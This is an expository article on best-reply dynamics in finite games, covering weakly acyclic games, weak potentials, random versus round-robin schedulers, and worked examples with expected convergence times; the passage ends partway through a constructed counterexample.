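# Best-reply dynamics with randomly ordered players in weakly acyclic games

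## What are best-reply paths and weakly acyclic games?

Best-reply dynamics is a model in game theory of how people, firms or networks that affect one another might settle into stable behaviour. The players start from any combination of actions. One player looks at what the others are doing and switches to the best action in response. Then another player does the same, and so on, until nobody can gain by switching. Each player reacts only to the others' current actions, so the players don't need to predict each other's behaviour or agree on a plan. Economists study the model because it offers one explanation of how an equilibrium could arise, and computer scientists study it because many distributed systems work best once they stop changing.

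Whether play settles at an equilibrium depends on the game and often on the order in which the players move. Some games reach an equilibrium under every order, and others under none. In a weakly acyclic game, every starting point has at least one order of moves that leads to an equilibrium, though other orders may cycle forever. *Game Connectivity and Adaptive Dynamics* (Johnston, Savery and colleagues, 2023) credits H. Peyton Young with bringing this class into the study of dynamics in a 1993 article. If the next player to move is chosen at random, the players may reach an equilibrium without anyone knowing which order leads there. How reliably this happens depends on exactly how the random choice is made.

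### Profiles, replies and arrows

A finite game has finitely many players, each with a finite list of actions. A profile is a list of one action for each player, so three players with two actions each have 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 profiles. Each player i has a payoff function uᵢ, which assigns a number to every profile. In a profile s, sᵢ is player i's action and s₋ᵢ is everyone else's actions. Only the order of each player's own payoffs matters in what follows, so Johnston and colleagues drop the numbers and give each player a ranking of the profiles.

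An action sᵢ is a best reply to the other players' actions s₋ᵢ if uᵢ(sᵢ, s₋ᵢ) ≥ uᵢ(x, s₋ᵢ) for every action x that player i could take. A better reply only has to give the player a higher payoff than their current action. If the player has only two actions, a better reply is always a best reply because there is no third action that could do better still, but with three or more actions it may not be.

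A pure equilibrium is a profile in which every player is playing a best reply. "Pure" means that players do not randomise between actions. The equilibrium is strict if each player's best reply is unique, so that anyone who deviates alone does worse. Otherwise, at least one player could switch to an equally good action.

The best replies in a game can be drawn as a directed graph with one point for each profile. An arrow runs from profile t to profile s if the two differ in exactly one player's action, and that player's action in s is a best reply to the others and gives the player a strictly higher payoff than the action in t. A best-reply path is a walk along these arrows, with one player moving at each step. A player who is not at a best reply can always switch to one, since some action in a finite list gives the highest payoff. The points with no outgoing arrows, which graph theorists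 call sinks, are therefore exactly the pure equilibria.

In *Preference graphs*, Biggar and Shames (2025) study a closely related graph, in which an arrow connects any two profiles that differ in a single player's action and points to the one that player prefers. They show that this graph is enough to identify dominated strategies, strict equilibria and several well-known classes of games. It also contains all the information about a game needed to determine where a sequence of single moves can end up.

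Some games have no sink at all. In matching pennies two players each show heads or tails. The first player, who chooses the row, wins if the coins match, and the second player, who chooses the column, wins if they differ. In each cell the row player's payoff comes first:

| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| **Heads** | 2, 0 | 0, 2 |
| **Tails** | 0, 2 | 2, 0 |

At (Heads, Heads), the column player switches to tails. The row player then switches to tails, the column player goes back to heads, and the row player does the same, which returns them to (Heads, Heads) after four moves. Each profile has exactly one arrow leading out because only one player gains by switching, so every order of play, random or otherwise, follows this same cycle.

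### Acyclic and weakly acyclic games

In an acyclic game, no best-reply path returns to a profile it has left. Since there are finitely many profiles, every path must end, and it can end only at an equilibrium. The order of moves affects which equilibrium the players reach and how long they take, but not whether they reach one.

In a weakly acyclic game, every profile has at least one best-reply path to a pure equilibrium, though the game may also contain cycles.

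Fabrikant, Jaggard and Schapira (2011), in *On the Structure of Weakly Acyclic Games*, illustrate the difference with an example from internet routing. Three network operators, 1, 2 and 3, send traffic to a common destination d. Each can use a direct link or pass its traffic to a neighbour, which forwards it along its own current route. Operator 1 most prefers the route through 3 and then 2, followed by the direct link, and then the route through 3 alone. It places no value on any other route. The preferences of operators 2 and 3 follow the same pattern, with 2 most preferring the route through 1 and then 3, and 3 the route through 2 and then 1.

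The only equilibrium is for all three operators to use their direct links. None can gain by switching alone, because its neighbour would send the traffic straight on to d, which is only its third-best route. Now suppose operator 1 sends through 3 while the other two go direct. Operator 1 would do better to go direct again, which would restore the equilibrium. But operator 2 can also gain, by sending through 1 and so through 3. If operator 2 moves first, operator 1 then goes direct, operator 3 starts sending through 2, operator 2 goes direct, operator 1 starts sending through 3, and operator 3 goes direct. These six moves are all best replies, and they return the network to where it started. Some orders of moves keep it on this circuit forever, even when every operator gets a turn again and again. Yet from several points on the circuit, a short path of best replies leads to the equilibrium.

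A game can have a pure equilibrium without being weakly acyclic. *Satisficing Paths to Equilibrium, Generalized Weakly Acyclic Games, and Learning* (Yongacoglu, Hickey and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with rows T, M, B and columns L, C, R. The only pure equilibrium is (T, L), where both players get 9, far more than at any other profile. On the four profiles that combine M or B with C or R, the players are in effect playing matching pennies for payoffs of 1 and 2. From any of these four, a player who switched alone to T or L would get 0. Best replies that start there therefore cycle among the four profiles and never reach (T, L), because both players would have to switch and the first to do so would get less.

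The same example shows why weak acyclicity is necessary if play is to reach an equilibrium from every profile. If a profile has no best-reply path to an equilibrium, players who start there and make only best replies one at a time will never reach one, whatever the scheduler (the rule that decides who moves next). Fabrikant and colleagues state the condition in terms of traps, which are minimal sets of profiles that play can enter but not leave. A game is weakly acyclic exactly when every trap consists of a single profile, which is then an equilibrium. Matching pennies has one trap of four profiles. The game of Yongacoglu and colleagues has two traps, one of four profiles and one containing only the equilibrium.

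### Potentials and weak potentials

A useful way to show that a process must stop is to find a quantity that rises with every step. If the quantity can take only finitely many values, the steps must come to an end. In game theory such a quantity is a potential: a function P that assigns a number to each profile, with P(s) > P(t) whenever an arrow leads from t to s. The number need not mean anything to the players, and it need not rise by the amount that the mover gains. (Monderer and Shapley's exact potential does track the size of the gain, and is correspondingly rarer.)

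A weak potential only has to increase along at least one arrow from each profile that is not an equilibrium. It may decrease along the others.

In *Potentials and Weak Potentials in Acyclic and Weakly Acyclic Games*, Milchtaich relates these functions to the two classes of games in a two-part theorem that goes back to Monderer and Shapley and to Kukushkin. The theorem uses priority rules. A priority rule removes some of the arrows but leaves every profile that is not an equilibrium with at least one outgoing arrow. For example, it might give one player precedence over another at a certain profile.

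In the first half, three properties of a finite game are equivalent:

1. The game is acyclic.
2. The game has a potential.
3. Every path, if the players keep extending it, comes to an end after finitely many moves.

In the second half, three weaker properties are equivalent:

1. Some priority rule for the game leaves no cycles.
2. The game has a weak potential.
3. From every profile, some path ends at an equilibrium.

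The last of these is the definition of a weakly acyclic game.

For the first half, suppose that the game is acyclic and has N profiles. No path visits a profile twice, so every path has at most N − 1 moves, and each profile s has a longest path starting from it. Let P(s) be minus the length of that path. If an arrow leads from t to s, then putting t in front of the longest path from s gives a path from t with one more move, so P(t) < P(s). Therefore P is a potential. Conversely, suppose that a game has both a potential P and a cycle. Then P would rise at every step around the cycle but end at its starting value, which is impossible. As for the third property, paths in an acyclic game have at most N − 1 moves, while in a game with a cycle the players can go round the cycle forever.

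The second half needs a different function, based on the shortest path, because a game with cycles may have no longest path. Suppose every profile has a path to an equilibrium, and let d(s) be the number of moves in the shortest such path from s. Then d(s) = 0 at an equilibrium. At any other profile, the first move of a shortest path reduces d by exactly one, so P(s) = −d(s) rises by one. Therefore P is a weak potential.

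We can turn a weak potential P into a priority rule by keeping only the arrows along which P rises. By the definition of a weak potential, every profile that is not an equilibrium still has an arrow out. P is a genuine potential for the remaining arrows, so by the first half they form no cycles. Such a priority rule in turn gives a path to an equilibrium from any starting profile. A path along the remaining arrows never visits a profile twice, so it ends within N − 1 moves, and it can end only at an equilibrium.

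Milchtaich's own example has three players with two actions each. Its graph has the same shape as that of the routing example without the handovers that no operator ever has reason to choose. The equilibrium has value 0. Six profiles form a ring around it, with values that alternate between −1 and −2. At the eighth profile, which has value −3, all three players want to move. Each ring profile with value −1 has two outgoing arrows, one to the equilibrium and one to the next profile on the ring, which has value −2.

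A weak potential guarantees much less than a potential. In an acyclic game, every move raises the potential P. In a weakly acyclic game, players do not see their distance to equilibrium in the graph and have no reason to care about it, and a best reply may increase it. The theorem shows that from every profile some sequence of movers leads to equilibrium, and it bounds the length of that sequence, but it does not give the players a reason to follow it.

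### Three graphs with similar names

So far an arrow has meant a switch to a best reply that raises the player's payoff. Papers define arrows differently, so "weakly acyclic" refers to different classes of games in different papers. Three versions of the graph are in common use.

| Graph | Switches that it includes | Profiles with no way out |
|---|---|---|
| Better-reply graph | To any action that pays more than the current one | Pure equilibria |
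| Improving best-reply graph | To a best reply that pays more than the current action | Pure equilibria |
| Young's best-reply graph | To any best reply, even one that pays the same as the current action | Strict equilibria |

Milchtaich calls the three graphs the improvement graph, the best-improvement graph and the best-reply graph. Fabrikant and colleagues call a game "weakly acyclic" when it has paths to equilibrium in the improvement graph, and add "under best response" when they mean paths in the best-improvement graph. Johnston and colleagues use "weakly acyclic" for games with improving best-reply paths to equilibrium. They called the class with better-reply paths "globally weakly acyclic" in 2023 and call it "better-response weakly acyclic" in *Game connectivity and adaptive dynamics in many-action games* (2026). The theorem on potentials holds for both the improvement graph and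 the best-improvement graph, provided "path" has the same meaning throughout.

The first two graphs have the same end points, and the better-reply graph contains every arrow of the best-reply graph and possibly more. The extra arrows can create cycles, but they can also open ways out of cycles. Acyclicity under better replies therefore implies acyclicity under best replies, which implies weak acyclicity under best replies, which in turn implies weak acyclicity under better replies.

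None of the steps can be reversed. For the first, Apt and Simon (2012), in *A Classification of Weakly Acyclic Games*, give a game with two rows and three columns in which better replies can go round four profiles for ever. They do so only as long as the column player keeps choosing the second-best answer to the top row, because the best answer leads straight to an equilibrium. The routing game settles the second, since it is weakly acyclic and has a best-reply cycle. The third takes a game in which players have to be less than fully greedy to get out of trouble. Fabrikant and colleagues use matching pennies with a third action, X, for each player:

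| | H | T | X |
|---|---|---|---|
| **H** | 2, 0 | 0, 2 | 0, 0 |
| **T** | 0, 2 | 2, 0 | 0, 0 |
| **X** | 0, 0 | 1, 0 | 3, 3 |

The only pure equilibrium is (X, X). From any profile in which exactly one player has chosen X, the other player can reach it in one step by also choosing X, which is a best reply. In the four profiles without an X, the best replies are the same as in matching pennies. They lead from (H, H) to (H, T), then to (T, T), then to (T, H) and back to (H, H), and no other best reply leads out of any of these profiles. If play starts in one of them and the players always choose best replies, they never choose X and so never reach the equilibrium.

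Under better replies, play can leave the cycle at (H, T). The row player gets 0 there and would get 2 by switching to T, but switching to X is also an improvement because it gives 1. The column player's best reply to X is X, which brings them to the equilibrium, where each gets 3. So the game is weakly acyclic under better replies but not under best replies. Dán's lecture slides *Computational Game Theory* (2025) show the two graphs of this game side by side. The single arrow from (H, T) to (X, T) gives all four profiles of the cycle a path to the equilibrium.

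Apt and Simon give another game of this kind, in which the column player must choose a second-best reply for play to reach an equilibrium. A guarantee for games that are weakly acyclic under better replies therefore does not carry over to players who always make best replies, since they may never reach an equilibrium.

Young's graph differs from the other two only where a player has more than one best reply. It then has arrows in both directions between those actions, although neither switch brings a gain. At an equilibrium with such a tie, a player can therefore still move, so the profile is no longer an end point. Bokrantz (2010), in *Nash equilibrium selection by convention*, explains why this fits adaptive play, the process Young had in mind, in which players reply to random samples of recent play. This process settles permanently only when the entire remembered past consists of one strict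 equilibrium.

Ties can make a game weakly acyclic under one definition but not the other. Apt and Simon give a small example, though for another purpose. The row player chooses T or B, and the column player chooses L, C or R. The row player gets 1 at (T, C) and (B, L), and 0 elsewhere. The column player gets 1 at (T, L), (T, R) and (B, C), and 0 elsewhere.

At (T, C) the column player can gain equally by switching to L or to R. Switching to L starts a cycle through (B, L) and (B, C) back to (T, C). Switching to R leads to (T, R), where neither player can gain. All other profiles have a path to (T, C), so the game is weakly acyclic with improving best replies. But at (T, R) the column player could switch to L, or the row player to B, without changing their own payoffs. Young's graph includes arrows for both switches, so it has no end point and the game is not weakly acyclic in Young's sense.

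A game can also be weakly acyclic when players may switch between equally good replies, but not when only improving moves count. Suppose players 1 and 2 have actions 0, 1 and 2, and player 3 has actions x and y. Under x, players 1 and 2 play matching pennies with 0 and 1, and choosing 2 lowers their payoff. Under y, each of them does best by choosing 2, whatever the other does. Player 3 is indifferent between x and y unless both of the others choose 2, in which case player 3 strictly prefers y. The profile (2, 2, y) is a strict equilibrium. If player 3 may switch from x to y without gaining, every profile has a path to this equilibrium. If only improving moves count, players 1 and 2 cycle forever when they start from 0 or 1 under x, because player 3 never gains by switching to y. So neither definition contains the other.

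In a game without ties, every pure equilibrium is strict, Young's graph is the same as the improving best-reply graph, and the two definitions agree. Johnston and colleagues call such games generic and point out that adding small random shocks to the payoffs, drawn independently from a continuous distribution, produces a generic game with probability one. But ties do arise in practice wherever the rules make two actions equivalent for a player.

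The graph used by Yongacoglu and colleagues also differs from all three graphs because its arrows allow several players who are not at a best reply to switch at the same time. It therefore contains paths that no sequence of single moves could follow.

From here on, a player who is already at a best reply keeps their current action, even if another action would do equally well. "Best-reply path" and "weakly acyclic" refer to the graph in which each arrow is one player's switch to a best reply that improves their payoff. If the graph also has arrows for other improving moves, the corresponding class of games is called "weakly acyclic under better replies".

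### A running example

A small game illustrates most of what can happen when the order of play varies. Players 1, 2 and 3 choose a, b and c, each of which is 0 or 1. A player gets a payoff of 1 for a best reply to the other two and 0 otherwise. The best replies are as follows.

- If c = 0, player 1 wants a to equal b, and player 2 wants b to differ from a.
- If c = 1, players 1 and 2 both want to choose 1.
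- Player 3 wants c = 1 if a = b = 1, and wants c = 0 in every other case.

Players 1 and 2 play matching pennies when c = 0 and have a common goal when c = 1. Player 3 switches to c = 1 only when the other two both play 1. The table lists every profile (a, b, c) with its outgoing arrows and the length of the shortest path from it to equilibrium.

| Profile | Who can gain, and where the move leads | Shortest path to equilibrium |
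|---|---|---|
| (1,1,1) | Nobody | 0 |
| (1,1,0) | Player 2, to (1,0,0); player 3, to (1,1,1) | 1 |
| (0,1,1) | Player 1, to (1,1,1); player 3, to (0,1,0) | 1 |
| (1,0,1) | Player 2, to (1,1,1); player 3, to (1,0,0) | 1 |
| (0,1,0) | Player 1, to (1,1,0) | 2 |
| (0,0,1) | Player 1, to (1,0,1); player 2, to (0,1,1); player 3, to (0,0,0) | 2 |
| (0,0,0) | Player 2, to (0,1,0) | 3 |
| (1,0,0) | Player 1, to (0,0,0) | 4 |

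The eight profiles form the corners of a cube, with c = 0 on the bottom face and c = 1 on the top. Each of the twelve edges has exactly one arrow, because no player is ever indifferent between their two actions. Having only two actions per player also makes better and best replies coincide, so all three graphs are the same for this game.

On the bottom face, the arrows form a cycle from (0,0,0) to (0,1,0), (1,1,0), (1,0,0) and back to (0,0,0). Players 2 and 1 take turns moving, and each move undoes what the other player has just gained. On the top face, all the arrows lead towards (1,1,1), the only equilibrium, which is strict. Three of the four vertical arrows point down into the cycle, and the only one pointing up goes from (1,1,0) to (1,1,1).

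Every profile has a path to (1,1,1), so the game is weakly acyclic, but the cycle means that it is not acyclic. The weak potential from Milchtaich's proof is the negative of the number in the last column of the table. It rises along eight of the arrows and falls along the other four. The largest falls, from −1 to −4, are on moves to (1,0,0). One of these is player 2's move from (1,1,0), which is a best reply.

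Once play is on the bottom face, it can leave only from (1,1,0). At the other three profiles of the cycle, only one player can gain by moving, and that move leads to the next profile of the cycle. At (1,1,0), players 2 and 3 can both gain. If player 3 moves first, c becomes 1 and play ends. If player 2 moves first, player 3 no longer has a reason to move until play returns to (1,1,0), which takes three more moves.

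## Why does drawing the next player at random lead to an equilibrium?

In the running example, play can leave the cycle only at (1,1,0), and only if player 3 gets a turn there before player 2. So the order of turns determines whether the players ever reach the equilibrium, and one order can lead to it while another that looks equally reasonable never does.

### Two fixed rotations

A fixed rotation repeats the same order of players forever. A player who is already at a best reply when their turn comes does not move. The table follows two rotations from (0,0,0). Each entry gives the player whose turn it is, followed by the resulting profile.

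| Turn | Rotation 1-2-3 | Rotation 1-3-2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Player 1: (0,0,0) | Player 1: (0,0,0) |
| 2 | Player 2: (0,1,0) | Player 3: (0,0,0) |
| 3 | Player 3: (0,1,0) | Player 2: (0,1,0) |
| 4 | Player 1: (1,1,0) | Player 1: (1,1,0) |
| 5 | Player 2: (1,0,0) | Player 3: (1,1,1) |
| 6 | Player 3: (1,0,0) | |
| 7 | Player 1: (0,0,0) | |

After turn 7 of the rotation 1-2-3, play is back where it was after turn 1, with player 2 next, so it repeats forever. The rotation 1-3-2 reaches the equilibrium on turn 5. Play can enter (1,1,0) only when player 1 moves from (0,1,0). Under 1-2-3, player 2 moves next and continues the cycle, while under 1-3-2, player 3 moves next and ends it. The rotation 1-3-2 reaches the equilibrium from all eight profiles, whoever goes first.

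Giving every player regular turns is not enough to guarantee that play reaches an equilibrium. In the rotation that fails, player 3 gets every third turn, but always at a profile where player 3 has nothing to gain by switching. *Best-Response Dynamics, Playing Sequences, and Convergence to Equilibrium in Random Games* (Heinrich, Jang and colleagues, 2022) uses a three-player game with the same pattern to compare two playing orders. A "clockwork" order can stay within four of the eight profiles forever, while a random order must eventually reach the equilibrium.

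### The theorem and its proof

The random order used here is the simplest kind, independent draws. The scheduler picks each next mover uniformly at random from all the players, regardless of what happened before. It uses no information about the game or about who could gain by moving. The following guarantee holds for games in which every best reply is unique.

**Theorem.** In a finite weakly acyclic game, best-reply play under independent draws reaches a pure equilibrium with probability 1 from every starting profile.

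*Congestion Games with Player-Specific Payoff Functions* (Milchtaich, 1996) gives a short proof of a more general version that divides time into blocks of equal length. For independent draws, the proof is as follows.

Let n be the number of players, and let d(s) be the number of moves in a shortest best-reply path from profile s to an equilibrium. Weak acyclicity means every profile has such a path. Let L be the largest of these distances, which exists because there are finitely many profiles. If the players start at an equilibrium, there is nothing to prove, so suppose L is at least 1.

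A shortest path from any profile s to an equilibrium has d(s) moves, each made by a particular player. The chance that the next d(s) draws pick these players in this order is n^(−d(s)), which is at least n^(−L) because d(s) is at most L. If the draws do pick them in this order, play follows the path, since each mover has only one best reply. Nobody moves after play reaches the equilibrium, so play stays there for the rest of the L turns. Therefore, from every profile, the chance of being at an equilibrium L turns later is at least p = n^(−L).

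The same p works for every starting profile, so it does not matter where a failed block leaves the players. They have at least the same chance in the next block. The probability that they are still not at an equilibrium after t blocks is at most

(1 − n^(−L))^t,

which tends to zero as t grows. This proves the theorem.

The expected number of blocks that the players begin before reaching an equilibrium is at most 1 + (1 − p) + (1 − p)² + … = 1/p = n^L. Each block has L turns, so the expected wait is at most L·n^L turns.

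Play reaches an equilibrium with probability 1, but some sequences of draws never lead to one. If the draws repeated 1-2-3 for ever, the running example would cycle as it does under the fixed rotation. The chance that the first 3m draws follow that pattern is 3^(−3m), which is less than one in 500 million for m = 7 (21 draws). Together, all the sequences that keep play on the cycle for ever have probability zero.

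### How long the running example takes

Write E(s) for the expected number of turns from profile s to the equilibrium under independent draws. At (1,0,0), (0,0,0) and (0,1,0) only one player can gain, and a given player waits three turns on average for a turn. So each of these profiles adds three turns to the wait from the next profile on the cycle:

- E(1,0,0) = 3 + E(0,0,0)
- E(0,0,0) = 3 + E(0,1,0)
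- E(0,1,0) = 3 + E(1,1,0)

At (1,1,0) the three possible draws do different things. Player 3 ends play, player 2 moves to (1,0,0), and player 1 does nothing. This gives

E(1,1,0) = 1 + ⅓·E(1,0,0) + ⅓·E(1,1,0).

The first three equations give E(1,0,0) = 9 + E(1,1,0). Substituting this into the last equation gives E(1,1,0) = 4 + ⅔·E(1,1,0), so E(1,1,0) = 12. Substituting this value back gives the other waits on the cycle, and the same method gives the waits for the profiles with c = 1.

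| Profile | Shortest path, in moves | Expected wait, in turns |
|---|---|---|
| (1,1,1) | 0 | 0 |
| (0,1,1) | 1 | 9 |
| (1,1,0) | 1 | 12 |
| (1,0,1) | 1 | 12 |
| (0,0,1) | 2 | 14 |
| (0,1,0) | 2 | 15 |
| (0,0,0) | 3 | 18 |
| (1,0,0) | 4 | 21 |

Here n = 3 and L = 4, so the general bound is 4·3⁴ = 324 turns, about fifteen times the longest true wait. The bound is loose because the proof counts only one way of succeeding. From (1,0,0), a block counts as a success only if the draws are exactly 1, 2, 1, 3, which has a 1 in 81 chance. In the game itself, most wrong draws are harmless. If the scheduler picks player 2 or 3 at (1,0,0), the actions stay the same and the scheduler draws again. A draw can send the players back only at (1,1,0), and even there player 3 is as likely as player 2 to get the first useful turn.

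During some turns of the wait, nobody moves. Ackermann and Röglin (2008), in *On the Convergence Time of the Best Response Dynamics*, draw only from the players who can gain, so someone moves every turn. With that scheduler, the expected wait from (0,0,0) falls from 18 turns to 7. The players go round the cycle as often as before, because players 2 and 3 are still equally likely to go first at (1,1,0).

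In other games the wait can be very long even though a short path to equilibrium exists. Ackermann and Röglin give the example of two-sided matching markets, where short paths of better replies lead from every start to a stable matching, but the expected wait under random play can grow exponentially with the size of the market. Knowing that the process ends therefore doesn't tell us how long it typically takes in large games.

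### Ties need random choices too

The proof used the uniqueness of best replies in one step, to ensure that the right player, once drawn, makes the move that continues the path. If that player has several best replies, they might choose a different one and leave the path.

The way a player breaks ties between best replies can keep play from reaching an equilibrium under any scheduler. In the two-by-three game of Apt and Simon, the column player's tie at (T, C) is between L, which starts a cycle, and R, which ends play at once. If this player always chooses L, drawing players at random does not help, because only one player can gain at each of the four profiles on the cycle, and the scheduler can delay that player's move but cannot change it.

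If the column player chooses between L and R by tossing a fair coin, each visit to (T, C) has an even chance of being the last. With two players, each move takes two turns on average, so the three moves from (T, L) back to (T, C) take six turns on average. The expected wait W from (T, C) therefore satisfies W = 2 + ½(6 + W), which gives W = 10.

Milchtaich's version of the theorem covers ties by requiring that each tied best reply have at least some fixed positive probability. Suppose that each player has at most k actions and chooses uniformly among tied best replies. Each step of the path then occurs with probability at least 1/(nk), and the proof works with nk in place of n. The choice need not be uniform, as long as every best reply that a path might require remains possible.

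### What the scheduler has to provide

The theorem does not require uniform draws, which only simplify the calculation. Milchtaich assumes only that, whatever has happened so far, each player who could gain has at least a fixed probability ε > 0 of moving next. A block of L moves then reaches an equilibrium with probability at least ε^L, and the probability that m blocks all fail is at most (1 − ε^L)^m.

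The draws can therefore be uneven. If the scheduler in the running example picks player 3 only once in a hundred turns and divides the rest equally between the other two, player 3 moves before player 2 on only about one in fifty visits to (1,1,0). The players go round the cycle many more times, but they still reach the equilibrium with probability 1.

The draws may also depend on the past. For example, a rule could forbid picking the same player twice in a row. This never excludes a player who could improve, because a player who has just had a turn is at a best reply and can't gain from another until someone else moves. Random rounds, in which everyone has one turn per round in a newly drawn order, are a harder case. A player who has already had a turn in the round may want to move again but can't until the next round, so Milchtaich's condition fails and the guarantee needs a separate argument.

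A fixed rotation breaks the condition at every turn, since it gives all players but one a chance of zero. Positive chances are also not enough if they can shrink towards zero. Suppose that player 3's chance of getting turn t is 1/2^(t+1), while players 1 and 2 share the remainder equally. The chance that player 3 ever gets a turn is at most ¼ + ⅛ + 1/16 + … = ½. From (0,0,0), play therefore has a chance of at least ½ of staying on the cycle for ever, although player 3 has a positive chance of getting each turn.

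The proof uses the finiteness of the game to ensure that there is a greatest distance to equilibrium, L. In a game with infinitely many profiles, every profile may have a path to equilibrium, but the distances may have no maximum. The chance of reaching an equilibrium within a block could then keep shrinking as play moves away from the equilibria, and the block argument would no longer rule out endless play.

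### Without weak acyclicity, some starts always fail

The converse also holds. A game that is not weakly acyclic has some profile with no best-reply path to an equilibrium. Each turn either changes nothing or follows an arrow of the graph, so players who start from that profile cannot reach an equilibrium under any scheduler.

Together, the two directions show that independent draws, with random choices among tied replies, lead to an equilibrium from every start exactly when a finite game is weakly acyclic. Yongacoglu and colleagues prove a theorem of the same form for a process in which dissatisfied players try actions at random. Their paths are defined differently, but the forward half of their proof also uses blocks, and the converse also relies on a start from which no path leads to an equilibrium.

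In a game that is not weakly acyclic, random play may still have a good chance of reaching an equilibrium from some starting profiles. In the three-by-three game of Yongacoglu and colleagues, play cannot reach the equilibrium (T, L) from the four profiles where the players are in effect playing matching pennies. At (T, C), though, both players get 0 and both can gain by switching. If the column player moves first, she switches to L and play reaches the equilibrium. If the row player moves first, he switches to M and play enters the matching-pennies cycle, which it can never leave. Each outcome has probability ½, and the same is true from (T, R), (M, L) and (B, L).

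### Which equilibrium the players reach

The theorem guarantees that play ends at an equilibrium, but when there are several it does not determine which one. Sometimes the starting point does. *Basins of Attraction in Two-Player Random Ordinal Potential Games* (Collevecchio, Mimun and colleagues, 2024) studies two-player games with an ordinal potential, a function that rises exactly when a player gains by switching actions. It divides the starting points into basins of attraction, one for each equilibrium.

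With more players, the order in which they are drawn can matter as much as the starting profile. Milchtaich gives a game in which three players each choose one of three options, and a player's payoff from an option falls when others choose it too. The game has two equilibria, (2,3,1) and (3,1,2), and a best-reply cycle of six profiles. Starting from (2,1,1), player 1 switches to option 3, then player 2 switches to option 3, and then player 3 switches to option 2. The players then switch back in the same order, which restores (2,1,1).

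The rotation 1-2-3 can therefore keep play on the cycle forever. But at each of the six profiles, a second player could also gain by moving, and that player's best reply leads directly to an equilibrium. From (2,1,1) it leads to (2,3,1), from (3,1,1) it leads to (3,1,2), and these two equilibria continue to alternate around the cycle.

Under independent draws, each turn on this cycle ends play, continues the cycle or changes nothing, with probability ⅓ each, so play takes three turns on average to reach an equilibrium. From (2,1,1), the first turn that changes the profile leads to (2,3,1) with probability ½. Otherwise play moves to a profile where (3,1,2) is the equilibrium one move away. If x is the chance of ending at (2,3,1) from (2,1,1), then by symmetry the chance from that next profile is 1 − x. This gives x = ½ + ½(1 − x), so x = ⅔, and play ends at (3,1,2) with probability ⅓.

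Ackermann and Röglin analyse a larger example in which n players sit in a circle and each chooses 0 or 1. Each player's best reply is to copy the neighbour on one particular side, so there are two equilibria, all 0 and all 1. Suppose k players in one unbroken stretch choose 0 and the rest choose 1. Exactly two players can gain by switching, one at the start of each stretch. One switch raises k by one, the other lowers it by one, and each is equally likely to come first. So k follows a random walk that stops at 0 or n.

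Play ends with everyone choosing 0 with probability k/n, after an average of k(n − k) moves, by the standard formulas for such a walk. With ten players split evenly, the two equilibria are equally likely and play takes 25 moves on average. Under independent draws, only two of the ten players can make a move at any turn, so the expected wait is 125 turns. The nearest equilibrium is five moves away, so L is at least 5 and the general bound is at least 5·10⁵ = 500,000 turns.

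Johnston and colleagues call a game connected if it has a pure equilibrium and every profile that is not an equilibrium has a best-reply path to every equilibrium. In a connected game with independent draws, play that starts outside the equilibria has a positive chance of reaching each of them, so if there are several, the starting profile doesn't determine where play will end.

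## Does the guarantee hold when everyone moves once per round?

When players are drawn independently to move, some can get more turns than others. With ten players, each has about a 35% chance of getting no turn in the first ten draws. Many procedures avoid this by giving everyone one turn per round, as when a committee goes round the table or a simulation updates every agent once before updating any agent again. Whether such a procedure is sure to reach an equilibrium in a weakly acyclic game depends on which of its steps are random.

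### Three meanings of "random round-robin"

The phrase "random round-robin" can describe three schedulers. With independent draws, a "round" just means n turns, where n is the number of players. With one random order repeated, the scheduler shuffles the players once before play starts and keeps that order throughout. With fresh random rounds, it reshuffles them before every round.

Titles and summaries do not always make clear which kind of random order a paper uses. In *Sink Equilibria and Convergence*, Goemans, Mirrokni and Vetta (2005) use "in a random order" to mean independent draws. Misiak and Dziubiński (2026) also use independent draws in *Convergence rates of random-order best-response dynamics in public good games on networks*. They report times in rounds of n steps, so the number of rounds is the average number of turns per player. Within a round, some players may move twice and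 others not at all.

The running example, started from (0,0,0), gives a different result for each scheduler:

| Scheduler | Chance of reaching the equilibrium | Average wait |
|---|---|---|
| Independent draws | 1 | 18 turns |
| One random order repeated | ½ | infinite, because half the orders cycle |
| Fresh random rounds | 1 | about 3.8 rounds, so at most 11.4 turns |

If the order is drawn at random once and then repeated every round, the players move in a fixed rotation. Three of the six possible orders (1-2-3, 2-3-1 and 3-1-2) are the same rotation with different starting points, and each keeps play on the cycle forever. The other three lead to the equilibrium. The initial draw therefore determines whether play ever reaches the equilibrium.

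Fresh random rounds do bring one. From (0,0,0), the order 2-1-3 leads to the equilibrium within a single round. Following all six orders from each profile on the cycle gives the expected number of rounds R, counting the round in which play ends:

- R(0,0,0) = 1 + ½·R(0,1,0) + ⅓·R(1,1,0)
- R(0,1,0) = 1 + ⅓·R(1,1,0) + ⅓·R(1,0,0)
- R(1,1,0) = 1 + ⅓·R(0,0,0) + ⅙·R(1,0,0)
- R(1,0,0) = 1 + ½·R(0,0,0) + ½·R(0,1,0)

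The solution has R(0,0,0) = 438/115, or about 3.8, so fresh rounds are quicker than independent draws in this game. In general, however, they are not as reliable.

### A game that fresh rounds never solve

With fresh rounds, between two consecutive turns of one player, any other player can move at most twice, once in the rest of the current round and once in the next. Independent draws impose no such limit. If the only way to equilibrium requires one player to go without a turn while another moves more than twice, play with fresh rounds will not reach it.

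The following game is a new construction for this purpose, not an example from the literature. Players 1 and 2 choose numbers x and y from 0, 1, 2 and 3. Player 3 chooses Q (for "quiet") or I (for "interrupt"). There are 4 × 4 × 2 = 32 profiles. A player gets 1 for a best reply and 0 for anything else, and the best replies are:

| Player | Best reply under Q | Best reply under I |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | y + 1, or 3 if y is already 3 | 0 |
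| 2 | x | 0 |

Player 3's best reply is Q if x = y = 0 or x = y = 3, and I in every other case.

Under Q, player 1 moves one step above player 2, and player 2 then moves up to match. Player 3 interrupts them at every step except the lowest and highest, and an interruption sends both back to 0. Every best reply is unique. Since the only payoffs are 0 and 1, every better reply is also a best reply.

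The only equilibrium is (3,3,Q). Under I, players 1 and 2 are both at best replies only when x = y = 0, and there player 3 would switch to Q. Under Q, they are both at best replies only if y = x and x = min(y + 1, 3), so x = min(x + 1, 3), which holds only for x = 3. At (3,3,Q), player 3 also prefers Q, so no player can gain by switching.

Every profile has a best-reply path to this equilibrium. From (0,0,Q), players 1 and 2 take turns, and (x,y) goes through (1,0), (1,1), (2,1), (2,2) and (3,2) to (3,3), in six moves. From any other profile with Q, player 2 first copies player 1 if their numbers differ, and play then follows the same sequence to (3,3). From a profile with I, players 1 and 2 switch to 0 unless they are there already, and player 3 switches to Q, which brings play to (0,0,Q). So the game is weakly acyclic. The profiles furthest from equilibrium, such as (1,1,I), are nine moves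 away.

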